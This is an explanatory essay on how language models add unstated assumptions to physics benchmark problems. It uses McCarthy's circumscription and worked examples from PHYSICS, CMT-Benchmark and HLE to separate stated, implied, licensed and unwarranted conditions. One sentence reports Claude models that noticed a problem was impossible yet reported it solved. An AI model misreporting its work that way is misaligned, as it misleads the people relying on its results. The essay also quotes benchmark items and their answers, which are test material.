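# Why language models add unstated assumptions to physics problems

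## What a physics problem states and what it leaves unsaid

A language model solving a physics problem sometimes adds a condition that the problem neither states nor implies, such as a low speed or a frictionless surface. The answer may then be wrong even if every later step is correct, because the model has solved a different problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues call this error "non-existent assumptions" in *PHYSICS* (2025).

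A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by producing text piece by piece. Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with a reference answer that counts as correct. The 2026 revision of one benchmark, PHYSICS, has 1,034 problems from the exams that physics students must pass before they begin doctoral research. It has 2,559 reference answers because one problem often asks for several results. Another language model marks the final response using the question and the reference answers. It is not given the reasoning trace, so a model loses marks for an added assumption only when the assumption shows in the result.

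To call a condition "added", one has to know which conditions were there to begin with, and no physics problem lists them all.

### The conditions behind one answer

Someone throws a stone over level ground at 20 m/s, at 30 degrees above the horizontal. How far away does it land? The usual solution uses the range formula R = v² sin 2θ / g, where v is the launch speed, θ the launch angle and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². That gives 400 × 0.866 / 9.8, or about 35.3 m.

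The problem gives only two numbers and the word "level", but the formula depends on much more. OpenStax's *Projectile Motion*, a chapter of a free university textbook, derives it for a projectile that is acted on only by gravity and that takes off from and lands on the same flat surface. The range must also be very small compared with the Earth's circumference, because over longer distances the ground curves away and gravity changes direction along the path. Over 35 m the ground drops by only about a tenth of a millimetre. The value of g is also specific to the Earth, and on the Moon the stone would fly six times as far, about 212 m.

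A post to Phys-L, a mailing list on physics teaching, *routine assumptions and plausible hypotheses ... or not* (2012), lists what an introductory class takes for granted: pulleys have no friction, the buoyancy of air does not matter, all speeds are small compared with the speed of light, "etc. etc. etc." According to the post, many of these assumptions are far from trivial. For example, the conventional g already includes the centrifugal effect of the Earth's rotation, while the same class ignores the Coriolis effect, a sideways deflection caused by the same rotation. There are reasons for including one and ignoring the other, but a beginner would not guess them.

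Judging a solution requires knowing what justifies each condition the solver uses. A stated condition is anything that the text or figure gives about the situation, including what to ignore. An implied condition follows from the stated ones, though not always obviously. *Proof Verification Technology and Elementary Physics* (Ernest Davis, 2018) discusses a problem in which a pendulum bob on a 1 m inelastic string drops from a point half a metre to the side of the attachment point. The problem doesn't state that the string is slack, but the two lengths imply it, and the bob falls freely for 0.87 m before the string becomes taut.

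A licensed assumption is an unstated condition that the conventions of physics problems entitle every solver to use. Whatever a solver adds beyond these is an unwarranted assumption. For the stone, the sorting looks like this:

| Condition | Kind | Grounds or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at 20 m/s, 30 degrees above the horizontal | Stated | In the text |
| Initial upward speed of 10 m/s | Implied | 20 × sin 30° |
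| No air resistance | Licensed | Convention of basic projectile problems |
| g = 9.8 m/s² all along the path | Licensed | Convention for short flights near the ground |
| Launch and landing at the same height | Licensed | Usual reading of "level ground" |
| Launch from a hand 1.5 m up | Unwarranted | Range becomes 37.8 m |
| Angle small enough that sin 2θ ≈ 2θ | Unwarranted | Range becomes 42.7 m |

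A realistic assumption can still be unwarranted. A real stone leaves the hand well above the ground, so a solver who adds a launch height of 1.5 m describes an actual throw better than the textbook does. But the problem gives no height, and no convention sets it at 1.5 m.

Some examiners list the assumptions that students may make. In its *Advanced Placement Physics 1 Table of Information*, the College Board tells candidates, who are mostly American high-school students, to assume an inertial frame of reference (one that does not accelerate), negligible air resistance, and ideal strings, springs and fluids, each "unless otherwise stated". Most problems come without such a list, and people disagree about how well ordinary teaching makes the assumptions clear. *Making expert processes visible* (2022) cites a complaint by David Hestenes, an influential researcher on physics teaching, that textbooks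 and instructors write down equations of motion without helping students identify all the assumptions behind them. Arons (1997), in *Teaching Introductory Physics*, thinks that most presentations state their idealisations clearly, and that students overlook them because exams hardly ever test them.

People can use an assumption without noticing it. In *Model-Based Reasoning in the Upper-Division Physics Laboratory* (2014), researchers had students think aloud as they predicted and measured the optical power of a light-emitting diode, and then list their assumptions. The students listed many, but none wrote that the light had a single wavelength. When the interviewers asked about the spectrum, every student immediately said they had assumed this. So if a solver doesn't list an assumption, that is poor evidence that they didn't make it.

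### Two reading rules

Competent solvers rely largely on two rules to turn a few lines of text into a definite problem. The first, the closed-world rule, is that nothing unmentioned acts on the system, such as wind, a second stone or a buried magnet. The name comes from "closed world assumption", the logicians' term that Davis uses for this rule. The second, the free-letter rule, is that a quantity given as a letter may take any physically permitted value unless the text restricts it.

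The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the closed-world rule a well-known formal treatment in *Circumscription* (1980). His example is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowing boat that seats two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. The expected solution is a sequence of eleven crossings. McCarthy imagines a solver who instead proposes walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge, since the puzzle doesn't exclude one. If the poser rules out bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When told the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

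Adding more sentences to the puzzle will not stop him, since there is always another bridge or another monster. McCarthy calls the general difficulty the qualification problem: a full statement of when a rowing boat will get someone across a river would have to mention oars, rowlocks, whether they fit each other, and so on without end. Circumscription replaces the endless list with a single conjecture, that the only things with a certain property are those that the known facts force to have it. Written out, for a property P and a body of facts A(P), it is the schema

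(A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

where Φ is any property one cares to substitute. If Φ meets every requirement that the facts place on P, and everything that has Φ also has P, then nothing has P without having Φ.

In the stone problem, P is "exerts a force on the stone", and the only fact given is that gravity does. Substituting "is gravity" for Φ makes both halves of the premise true, so it follows that nothing except gravity exerts a force on the stone. If the problem also mentions a steady headwind, the substitution no longer fits the facts and the conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary deduction, by contrast, adding premises never removes a conclusion. McCarthy calls reasoning non-monotonic when new facts can remove conclusions, and the College Board's "unless otherwise stated" works the same way.

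McCarthy thought that someone solving a puzzle can treat the conjecture as settled, but that outside puzzles it is only a hypothesis that further facts may overturn. Someone who met six real travellers on a riverbank would look around for a bridge. An exam problem is a puzzle in this sense, so the reader can assume it contains nothing like an unmentioned bridge.

### What circumscription leaves open

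Air resistance is the first difficulty in applying the puzzle convention to physics problems. In McCarthy's formulation, the convention excludes objects unless the text mentions them or their existence follows from the text together with common-sense knowledge. Everyone knows that a stone thrown outdoors moves through air and that air slows things down, so circumscription applied to common-sense knowledge would keep air resistance in the problem. Solvers may ignore it because of a separate convention, which is why the College Board has to print that convention.

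Magnitudes are even harder to handle. Circumscription narrows the set of things that have a property. It doesn't determine how large a quantity is, so it cannot settle whether a solver may treat a speed v as small compared with the speed of light. McCarthy's later version, in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), minimises abnormality, and a programmer could use it to conclude that v is small by classing high speeds as abnormal. But the programmer would then be assuming the answer to the original question of whether high speeds are abnormal in this problem.

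McCarthy pointed out that the results of circumscription depend on the vocabulary used to express the facts, and compared choosing a vocabulary to choosing a coordinate system. He also showed that circumscription does not always select one reading. From "A is a block or B is a block" it yields only that A is the sole block or B is. A program that used circumscription would also need subject-specific rules of thumb for deciding which conjectures to make and when to withdraw them. Such rules are a large part of what a physics student learns.

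The free-letter rule settles much of what a problem leaves unsaid about quantities. Suppose the stone problem gives v and θ as letters. The answer is v² sin 2θ / g. A solver who assumes, without saying so, that the angle is small will write 2v²θ / g, with θ in radians. At 5 degrees the two expressions agree to within about half a percent, but at 30 degrees the second gives a range 21 percent too long. At 90 degrees, with v = 20 m/s, it gives 128 m for a stone thrown straight up, when the correct range is zero. The marking rules of Zhao and colleagues would reject the small-angle answer, because they require a symbolic result to be algebraically equivalent to the reference and count a missing factor as an error. Symbolic results make up 1,547 of their 2,559 reference answers, so how a solver reads letters matters for most of the benchmark.

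The free-letter rule has to work within the licensed assumptions, however, and reasonable people can disagree about what those are. In an introductory mechanics course, ½mv² is the right kinetic energy for a body of mass m and speed v because the course licenses the assumption of low speeds, even though the formula gives a value 28 percent too low at six-tenths of the speed of light. If a problem mentions the speed of light, or asks about an effect that appears only near it, that assumption is no longer licensed, and v can take any value up to the speed of light. The solver has to work out which case applies from the rest of the problem, since the letter v is the same in both.

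### Choosing the idealisation

Arithmetic exercises also depend on the closed-world rule. Davis considers a puzzle in which two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at 75 and 25 mph while a bird flies back and forth between them at 150 mph. The trains meet after an hour, so the bird covers 150 miles, provided that it never rests and no hawk attacks it. A reader who assumes this has very little left to decide about how to model the trains or the bird.

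Davis lists the choices open to anyone who models a pendulum. The string can be treated as a rigid rod, an upper limit on the bob's distance from the support, or an elastic cord. It can have mass or none, and it may or may not twist. The frame of reference can stand still or turn with the Earth. Few people would think of a turning frame if it weren't needed for Foucault's pendulum, whose plane of swing slowly turns. Each choice is an idealisation, a deliberate simplification of the physical situation, and the right one depends on the question being answered. Sometimes one solution needs two idealisations. For example, an analysis of tides may treat a planet as a point to calculate the moon's orbit, and then as an extended body to calculate how the water moves.

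A cautious solver cannot avoid making assumptions by picking the most detailed model available. A model in which the string only fixes a distance requires its length, but a realistic model also requires its radius and material properties, which the problem will not supply. When Davis tried to write down everything in his own three-sentence pendulum problem, he needed 23 numbered axioms, not counting the underlying mathematics. In one of them, he simply stipulates that gravity and the string are the only forces on the bob. Even so, he admits he "cheated" by building in the assumption that masses and attachments never change.

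Solving a physics problem requires assumptions, and the skill is in choosing ones that the text and the conventions support. If these still allow more than one answer, the problem is under-specified, and no rule for reading it can settle the answer. Physics courses rarely train this skill directly. *Rediscovering Practice and Inquiry in Academic Education* (2022), an account of inquiry teaching at a European university, reports that students almost never make their own simplifying assumptions in exercise classes, because the lecturer or the exercise has already made them. In *The importance of learning to make assumptions*, David Fortus (2008) recorded people with at least a bachelor's degree in physics thinking aloud as they worked on three well-defined problems and one real-world problem that left the assumptions to them, all based on the same physics. Fortus found that the hardest step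 for every participant was making the assumptions that turned the real-world problem into a well-defined one, and that only those who had made such assumptions before managed to solve it.

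## When an added assumption is an error

Every solver has to assume something, so an assumption in a model's solution is not in itself a mistake. In the 2025 version of PHYSICS, Zhao and colleagues describe the error as introducing "extraneous conditions that were not explicitly provided in the original question". They say these conditions alter the problem's scope and lead to incorrect conclusions.

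Read literally, this description is too broad. Basic projectile problems don't state that the air is still, but a solver who assumes it has done nothing wrong. The description also ties the error to a wrong conclusion, so it doesn't account for an added condition that happens to do no harm. Zhao and colleagues also ask for models that introduce no "unwarranted premises", but they don't explain what would warrant a premise.

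### A test for added assumptions

A sharper definition, which goes beyond PHYSICS, is that an added assumption is unwarranted if it excludes any physical situation that fits the problem's stated conditions and licensed assumptions. It is harmful if the answer is different in the situations it excludes.

Let S be the set of situations that fit the problem, and H the set of situations in which the added assumption is true. The assumption is unwarranted if S contains a situation outside H. It does damage if the solver's answer is right for every situation in both S and H but wrong for some situation in S outside H.

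In the thrown-stone example, the stone has launch speed v and angle θ, and the set S contains throws at every angle with stones of every mass. Assuming a small angle excludes the steep throws, and the resulting range formula, 2v²θ/g, is wrong for them. Assuming a mass of 1 kg is also unwarranted, because it excludes stones of every other mass, but it is harmless because the range doesn't depend on mass. An implied condition, such as the stone's initial upward speed being v sin θ, excludes nothing because it holds for every throw. A choice of coordinates, such as pointing the x-axis along the throw, also excludes nothing because it changes only the description.

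Whether an added assumption makes the answer wrong depends on what the question asks. If it asked for the stone's kinetic energy at launch, the solver who had assumed a mass of 1 kg would answer v²/2, which is wrong for every other mass. The size of the error also varies. Zhao and colleagues accept a numerical answer within 1 percent of the reference, so an assumption that changes the answer slightly can pass unnoticed in a numerical problem. In a symbolic problem, they would mark the answer wrong because they require exact equivalence.

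Whether an added assumption is an error is a separate question from whether the solver discloses it. A solver who writes "2v²θ/g, for small θ" has made a true statement, and a reader can see where it stops applying, but it still doesn't give the range of a throw at 45 degrees. Disclosure helps the reader notice the error and perhaps correct it. A solver who silently assumes the stone weighs a kilogram has hidden an assumption, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the range. Constraint-faithful reasoning means solving the problem under exactly its stated conditions and licensed assumptions, and saying so when anything further is added.

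The definition takes the list of licensed assumptions as given, so two physicists who disagree about whether a course licenses the assumption of low speeds will also disagree about whether some added assumptions are errors. The definition turns their disagreement into the specific question of whether fast-moving bodies belong in S.

### A low speed that nobody stated

The 2026 revision of PHYSICS illustrates the error with a problem about light. A point source emits light of frequency f, and an observer moves past it in a straight line at constant speed v. The closest the observer gets to the source is a distance d. The task is to derive a formula for the frequency the observer measures at a distance x from the point of closest approach. Zhao and colleagues show the answer given by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba that anyone can download.

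The simplest way to the correct answer is to work in the frame of reference in which the source is at rest. Wave crests leave the source f times a second and spread out as spheres, one wavelength (c/f) apart, where c is the speed of light. Let x be negative while the observer approaches and positive afterwards. The observer's distance from the source is √(d² + x²), and this distance grows at the rate

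v_r = vx / √(d² + x²)

which is the part of the velocity that points along the line of sight. Crests travel outwards at c, so they pass the observer at a rate of f(1 − v_r/c). This is the classical Doppler result for a moving observer, and it counts crests per second on clocks at rest relative to the source.

The observer uses a different clock. According to relativity, a clock moving at speed v runs slow by the factor γ = 1/√(1 − β²), where β = v/c. Less time passes for the observer between one crest and the next, so the measured frequency is higher by that factor:

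f′ = γf (1 − βx / √(d² + x²))

Qwen3.5-9B wrote that an exact formula would involve γ, but then used the classical approximation "given the likely context (Chapter 3)", although the question mentions no chapter. Its final answer was f(1 − vx / (c√(x² + d²))), which lacks the γ in the reference answer but is otherwise correct.

The model's assumption is clearly an error under the definition. The question gives the speed as a letter, so S contains observers at every speed below that of light. The assumption excludes the fast ones, and the model's answer is wrong for them. The model's formula divided by the correct one is 1/γ, so its frequency is too low by the fraction 1 − 1/γ at every position along the line. The error is 20 percent at six-tenths of the speed of light and 0.5 percent at a tenth. It reaches 1 percent at β ≈ 0.14, or about 42,000 km/s. If the question had given a speed below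 that and asked for a number, the classical answer would have been within the 1 percent tolerance.

If the question asked for the change in frequency at closest approach, the classical formula would be wrong even at low speed. At that point v_r is zero, so the formula gives no change, but the true change is (γ − 1)f, or roughly β²f/2 at low speeds. This is tiny at everyday speeds, but an answer of zero would miss the whole effect. Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell first measured the second-order correction to the Doppler shift in the late 1930s.

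The other questions that Zhao and colleagues print in their appendices are evidence against assuming low speeds just because a problem is about optics. One gives an observer "a non-relativistic velocity", another concerns "a nonrelativistic particle", and a third specifies which lengths are much smaller than which. The people who wrote these questions stated limits when they wanted them. The questions come from many sources, so they don't prove what any particular writer intended, but they make "no limit" the more natural reading of a question that gives none.

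The classical treatment is also a poor convention for light, because its answer depends on which body the solver treats as moving. If the observer moves straight toward the source at 0.6c, the classical answer is 1.6f. If the source moves straight toward the observer at the same speed, it is f/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5f. Relativity gives 2f in both cases. The two classical answers nearly agree only at low speeds, so a solver who uses either one is already assuming a low speed.

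When there was a dispute over an approximation in PHYSICS, Zhao and colleagues kept the original reference answer. A solver who is unsure which answer the setter wants still has good reason to give the general one. The relativistic formula reduces to the classical one when β is small, and the solver can point this out in a sentence. A reader given only the classical formula would have to redo the physics to get the relativistic one.

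### The exact formula that was not exact

The formula that Qwen3.5-9B recalled and rejected was

f′ = f √((1 − v_r/c) / (1 + v_r/c))

The formula the model recalled is wrong for this problem, so Zhao and colleagues give the model too much credit when they comment that it recognised the relativistic formula and then dropped the Lorentz factor, γ. *Doppler effect for light*, a page of astronomy notes from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, gives the same square root and defines its velocity as the velocity along the line of sight. The formula is exact when all the motion is along that line, but an observer who passes at a distance d also moves sideways.

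The square root equals (1 − v_r/c) / √(1 − v_r²/c²). The numerator correctly accounts for the rate at which crests reach the observer, but the denominator bases the slowing of the observer's clock on v_r alone. A moving clock slows according to its full speed, whatever its direction. At closest approach v_r is zero, so the recalled formula includes no clock slowing and gives no shift.

The University of Virginia lecture notes *The Doppler Effect* work out the pitch heard from a source that passes at an angle, then caution that a result which seems very reasonable for sound "is not the case for light". They also discuss a jet overhead, whose sound comes from a point the jet has already left. That complication does not arise here because the source is at rest in the frame of the calculation.

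For an observer at 0.6c, the three formulas give these values of f′/f:

| Observer's position | Correct | Model's answer | Formula the model recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far away, approaching | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| x = −d | 1.78 | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Closest approach | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x = d | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Far away, receding | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The recalled formula is right only at the far ends of the path, where almost all of the motion is along the line of sight. At x = ±d it is about 12 percent too low, and at closest approach it is as wrong as the answer the model gave. So Qwen3.5-9B would still have failed if it had made no assumption about the speed and had used the formula it remembered. "Non-existent assumptions" is a fair label for the answer it gave, but the example cannot show that the model would have solved the problem without the assumption.

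### The spinning flashlight

The example in the 2025 version of PHYSICS is much weaker. An astronaut leaves a switched-on flashlight floating in space. It is spin-stabilised, defined in the question as rotating about its own axis, and its batteries last two hours. The task is to find how much speed the flashlight gains from the light it emits.

Light carries momentum. Course notes from the University of Illinois give the relation as p = E/c for light of energy E, and mention that a laser beam can deflect a thin suspended foil. A flashlight that shines with power P for a time t gives off energy Pt, so its beam carries away momentum Pt/c. The flashlight recoils with the same momentum in the opposite direction, and if its mass is m it gains a speed of

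v = Pt / (mc)

The question doesn't give the power P or the mass m. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, assumed a "typical" power of 10 W and a mass of 1 kg, and got 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ m/s. The reference solution uses the same formula with example values of 1 W and 0.3 kg, and gets 8 × 10⁻⁵ m/s. The speed is proportional to the ratio of power to mass, so GPT-4o's speed is three times as large because its assumed ratio is.

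Zhao and colleagues criticise GPT-4o for assuming that the rotation does not affect the propulsion, not for these numbers. They argue that if the flashlight spins, the direction of the light keeps changing and the net thrust could average out to zero.

This charge fails because a flashlight's own axis runs along its beam, so rotation about that axis doesn't change the beam's direction. Anyone can check this by twisting a flashlight while watching the spot on the wall. Spin also gives the flashlight angular momentum, which keeps small disturbances from turning it aside, and engineers spin-stabilise objects for this reason. The thrust therefore keeps its direction in every situation that fits the question. GPT-4o's assumption excludes none of these situations, so it counts as an implied condition.

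The reference solution relies on the same condition, since it derives the formula for a flashlight whose orientation does not change. If rotation made the thrust average out, the reference answer would also be wrong. For example, if the flashlight tumbled end over end once a second, its speed with GPT-4o's figures would never exceed about 10⁻⁸ m/s, because each half-turn would undo the push of the one before. GPT-4o's answer and the reference figure would both be too high by a factor of more than 20,000.

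One physical effect could make the criticism seem stronger. A long, thin body that spins about its long axis and slowly loses energy to internal flexing tends to end up tumbling, as the first American satellite, Explorer 1, did in 1958. A flashlight is long and thin, so a real one might do the same over two hours. But in the question, the spin stabilises the flashlight. Critics who let it tumble have added a condition of their own, replacing a stated condition with a more realistic one.

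It is fairer to criticize GPT-4o for assuming a power and a mass. Flashlights with other values fit the question equally well and gain different speeds, so only the formula is right for all of them. The reference solution gives the formula as its result and the number as an illustration, while GPT-4o gave the number as its final answer. On the definition above, its choice of 10 W and 1 kg is unwarranted and does damage. However, GPT-4o fully disclosed these values, so a reader who has the real power and mass can correct the result in one line. Much of the fault lies with the question, which calls for a speed but omits the values needed to calculate it.

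Both solutions also assume that the light leaves in a narrow beam. The reference solution makes this assumption explicit and explains it by a bulb at the focus of a parabolic reflector. GPT-4o set the force equal to P/c, which is true only for a narrow beam, without stating the assumption. If the light spread evenly over all forward directions, the sideways parts of its momentum would cancel and the flashlight would gain half as much speed. The word "flashlight" probably justifies assuming a beam, but the reference solution is more careful.

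In the 2026 revision, Zhao and colleagues illustrate the error with the passing observer instead of the flashlight. They also describe the error more precisely, saying that the model introduced an approximation that the problem statement did not warrant.

### Other errors that look like added assumptions

Almost any mistake can be reworded as an assumption. Someone who gets a sign wrong has, in a sense, assumed that the sign was positive. To distinguish assumptions from such mistakes, it helps to ask whether the added statement could be true in some situation that the text and figure describe and the laws of physics allow. An observer's speed could be low, since some observers are slow. A stone could also be launched from 1.5 m up, since only convention rules that out. If no such situation exists, the solver has got the physics wrong or misread something.

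In the 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues classify one error in two ways. The question asks for a small relativistic correction to the lowest energy of a quantum particle in a spring-like potential, and the calculation needs the average of the fourth power of the momentum, written ⟨p⁴⟩. GPT-4o set this equal to the square of the average of p². Zhao and colleagues discuss this as a failure to integrate professional knowledge, but the error category printed beneath it is "Error Assumptions". In the lowest state the possible momenta follow a bell curve centred on zero, for which ⟨p⁴⟩ is three times ⟨p²⟩². No choice of mass or frequency makes the two equal, so GPT-4o used a false identity rather than narrowing the problem to a special case. The reference answer is also wrong. Zhao and colleagues print an energy shift of −15/32 in units of (ħω)²/mc², but the value of ⟨p⁴⟩ they give as correct leads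 to −3/32.

A case in the 2026 appendix looks even more like an invented condition. An iron rod of radius R, magnetised along its length with strength M, is bent into a ring with a narrow gap of width w. The task is to find the magnetic field at the centre of the gap. One can replace the magnetised iron with currents that produce the same field. On any surface, the equivalent current per unit length is **M** × **n**, where **n** is the unit vector pointing straight out of the surface. Along the side of the rod, **M** and **n** are at right angles, so a current of M per unit length circulates around the rod, as in a coil. On the two cut faces, they are parallel, so the current is zero.

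A complete ring would have a field of μ₀M inside it. The gap removes a band of current of width w, which would have contributed μ₀Mw/2R at the gap's centre, so the field there is μ₀M(1 − w/2R). If w is a tenth of the rod's radius R, the correction is 5 percent. Qwen3.5-9B instead put two opposing sheets of current on the cut faces and got a field of μ₀M in the wrong direction.

Zhao and colleagues file the case under lack of professional knowledge, and the further question supports them. The text gives the direction of the magnetisation and, by the law for equivalent currents, the cut faces then carry no such currents. Zhao and colleagues also write that the model was "inventing" the sheets, and one could easily class them with McCarthy's sea monster as objects that the problem never mentions. But a live coil wound around the rod would be an added assumption, because such a coil is possible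 and the problem doesn't have one, whereas the law rules out the sheets.

Misreadings can also conflict with the text. In another 2026 case, each molecule in a box has two sites, and each site can hold one gas particle in either of two states with different binding energies. The question asks for the fraction of molecules with exactly one site full. Qwen3.5-9B gave one energy to the first site and the other to the second, which assumes, contrary to the text, that each site has only one state. At low pressure, a correct calculation from this reading would give half the true fraction, because it omits one of the two states at each site.

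The person who labels an answer a misunderstanding can also misread the question. In an example of misunderstanding from the 2025 paper, a question asks for a proof that the magnetic field B₀(x, −y)/a obeys Maxwell's equations in free space. The model InternVL2.5 found that the curl of the field is zero, so no current flows there. Zhao and colleagues mark this as wrong and insist that a current must be present, which adds a current to a region the question describes as empty. But the curl is zero, because the x-component of the field depends only on x and the y-component only on y, and their own reference solution also finds this.

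A model can also cite context without changing the physical situation in the problem. Asked for the smallest and largest momenta of neutrinos from a beam of decaying particles, Qwen3.5-9B correctly calculated a minimum of about 10 keV/c. It then wrote that "given the context" this was effectively zero, and reported both values. The phrase resembles its remark about Chapter 3, but here the guess was about how to present a result, and it excluded none of the decays that the question covers. Zhao and colleagues rejected the answer because it hedged between two values, and classed this as a fault of form.

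The hardest case to classify is a problem about two long metal cylinders, one inside the other, with the outer at a potential V above the inner. The text gives their radii as a and b and refers to a figure, in which b is the inner radius and a the outer. Textbooks usually label them the other way round, and Qwen3.5-9B followed that convention. Its expression for the field has ln(b/a) where the reference answer has ln(a/b), which reverses the sign. With an inner radius of 1 cm, an outer radius of 2 cm and 100 V between the cylinders, both expressions give a field of magnitude 9.6 kV/m, approximately, midway between them, but the model's field points outwards instead of inwards.

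Zhao and colleagues call this a misread figure, but they explain it by saying that the model assumed the standard convention instead of reading the labels. Both descriptions have some merit. The result is a misreading because the figure is part of the problem and rules out the model's lettering. Without the figure, the text would have allowed either lettering, and the same choice would have been an unwarranted assumption. A model that confused the figure's labels would produce the same formula as a model that never used the figure, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the model reached its answer.

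## How an added assumption changes the problem and its answer

An unwarranted assumption changes which physical situations an answer covers. It may narrow the problem to a special case, or it may conflict with something the problem states, so that the answer describes situations the problem rules out.

### Narrowing and replacement

S is again the set of situations that fit the problem, and H is the set in which the added assumption is true. An assumption narrows the problem when H contains some of S but not all of it. Qwen3.5-9B narrowed the passing-observer problem by assuming a low speed, because S includes both slow and fast observers. An assumption replaces the problem when H and S have no situations in common.

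The wording of a problem can decide whether an added assumption contradicts the problem or only narrows it. Suppose a block slides down a 30-degree slope with a coefficient of friction of 0.2. The block accelerates at 9.8 × (sin 30° − 0.2 cos 30°), or 3.2 m/s². A solver who assumes the slope is frictionless gets 4.9 m/s², which is wrong for every situation that fits the problem. If the text instead gives the coefficient as μ, which may be zero, the same assumption only narrows the problem, and 4.9 m/s² is correct when μ is zero.

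*CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes how an added assumption changed one of its 50 research-level problems on condensed matter, the physics of solids and other many-particle systems. The problem concerns a lattice of nine sites, each of which can be empty, hold one electron with either spin, or hold two electrons with opposite spins. The text lists the system's symmetries, tells the solver not to add any others, and asks how many separate blocks these symmetries divide the states into. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, wrote that it assumed the number of electrons was conserved. A conserved quantity corresponds to a symmetry, so the text had ruled this out. Nine sites can hold from 0 to 18 electrons, so the assumption splits the states into 19 groups before the solver has used any of the listed symmetries.

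The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash assumed only that an even number of electrons stays even and an odd number stays odd. Pan and colleagues count this as a subtler form of the same error, because physicists often take the assumption for granted. It holds even in the usual theory of superconductors, where the number of electrons can vary, but only by two at a time. The assumption would be reasonable in most problems, but this problem excluded it.

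The same error can be a misreading in how it arose and a replacement in its effect on the answer. For example, a solver who overlooks a sentence can easily end up solving a different problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was also an added assumption, since the model introduced a condition and called it an assumption.

A solver can also replace a problem without stating any assumption, by answering for a more familiar system. Another CMT-Benchmark question gives the equations of motion for a particle that propels itself at constant speed while its direction changes, partly at random. It asks whether the particle violates the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which relates a system's response to a small push to its spontaneous fluctuations. The theorem holds in this case because the equations steer the particle so that, in the long run, it visits each place as often as an ordinary particle at a fixed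 temperature would. All four models that Pan and colleagues quote answered that the particle violates the theorem. Self-propelled particles often do, and the models relied on that instead of working through the equations in the question.

Dropping a stated condition has a similar effect. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes tests in which some Claude models, given a problem with conflicting data, set aside one piece of the stated data and solved what remained.

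### The questions GPT-5.6-Sol kept missing

The models that Pan and colleagues quote are old, and stronger models make fewer mistakes on such problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists correct or remove faulty questions in six benchmarks, then examined what OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still got wrong. On 45 of the 462 remaining questions, the model gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. Nineteen of these came from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of difficult academic questions written by experts.

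Ansari and colleagues discuss six of the 45 questions. CritPt, which appears in the table below, consists of research-level physics challenges, and PHYBench includes problems up to Physics Olympiad level. The table's last column uses the definitions given here, not the auditors' headings.

| Question | What the model did | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| CritPt, challenge 18 | Left out the complex phase of parameters that describe how particles respond to light | Added assumption, narrowing |
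| CMT-Benchmark, question 33 | Accepted that a system is superconducting, although the question allows a case in which electrons cannot move between sites | Added assumption, narrowing, if the model overlooked the case |
| HLE, exploding projectile | Applied a centre-of-mass argument to the points where the fragments land | Added assumption, narrowing |
| HLE, theoretical physics | Took an extra minus sign from a paper on a related but different quantity | Misapplied result |
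| PHYBench, question 708 | Used a wavelength that the question explicitly excludes | Stated condition disregarded |
| HLE, particle physics | Found the right three numbers, then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves | Different quantity reported |

The minus sign appeared in three of the four attempts, and each of the other errors appeared in all four. Ansari and colleagues do not sort all 45 questions, so the six examples cannot show how much of the remainder comes from added assumptions.

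CritPt challenge 18 is the clearest case of narrowing. A complex parameter has a size and a phase, and here the phase describes how far a particle's response lags behind the light wave. A real parameter restricts that lag to zero or exactly half a cycle. One attempt explicitly assumed real parameters, and the other three left out the phase without saying so. According to Ansari and colleagues, both choices remove contributions that can change both the sign of the predicted coupling between the particles and where that coupling is zero.

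A simplified formula, not the one in the challenge, shows how this can happen. Suppose that two particles a distance r apart, in light of wavelength λ, have a coupling proportional to cos(2πr/λ + φ), where φ is the phase difference between the two parameters. If both parameters are real and positive, φ is zero and the coupling first vanishes at a quarter of a wavelength. If φ is 30 degrees, it first vanishes at a sixth of a wavelength. At a fifth of a wavelength, the cosine is 0.31 if φ is zero and −0.21 if φ is 30 degrees, so a solver who wrongly assumed real, positive parameters would get the wrong sign.

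In CMT-Benchmark question 33, the hopping strength t measures how readily electrons move between sites, and the question allows it to be zero. In that case electrons can still form pairs, but the pairs cannot move or carry current, so the system is not superconducting. Accepting the claim that it is superconducting amounts to assuming that t is not zero. However, Ansari and colleagues' account is inconsistent. They write that all four attempts overlooked this limit, but also that the model "identifies this limit as a counterexample". If the model did identify it and still accepted the claim, it made a mistake in logic rather than adding an assumption.

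Ansari and colleagues classify both the exploding-projectile error and the minus-sign error as applying valid results outside their scope. The projectile argument holds only if the fragments land at the same time. This happens in some explosions, so the model narrowed the problem. The minus sign belongs to a different quantity, so it doesn't correspond to a special case of the problem. A solver could have made the sign error while respecting every stated condition.

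The case of the excluded wavelength is closer to replacement, since the model contradicted the text. Apart from that choice, all four attempts reached an expression equivalent to the reference answer. Ansari and colleagues treat the error as a failure to track which quantities the question allows as inputs, and nothing in their description suggests that the model added a condition about the light.

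### A projectile that bursts in mid-air

The projectile argument is an example of a valid shortcut that depends on a condition. UCF's textbook chapter *Linear Momentum and Collisions* defines the centre of mass as the weighted average position of the mass. When a projectile explodes in flight, the forces between the pieces cancel, so the centre of mass continues along the original path as long as gravity is the only outside force. If all the pieces land at the same time, the mass-weighted average of their landing points is where the intact projectile would have landed.

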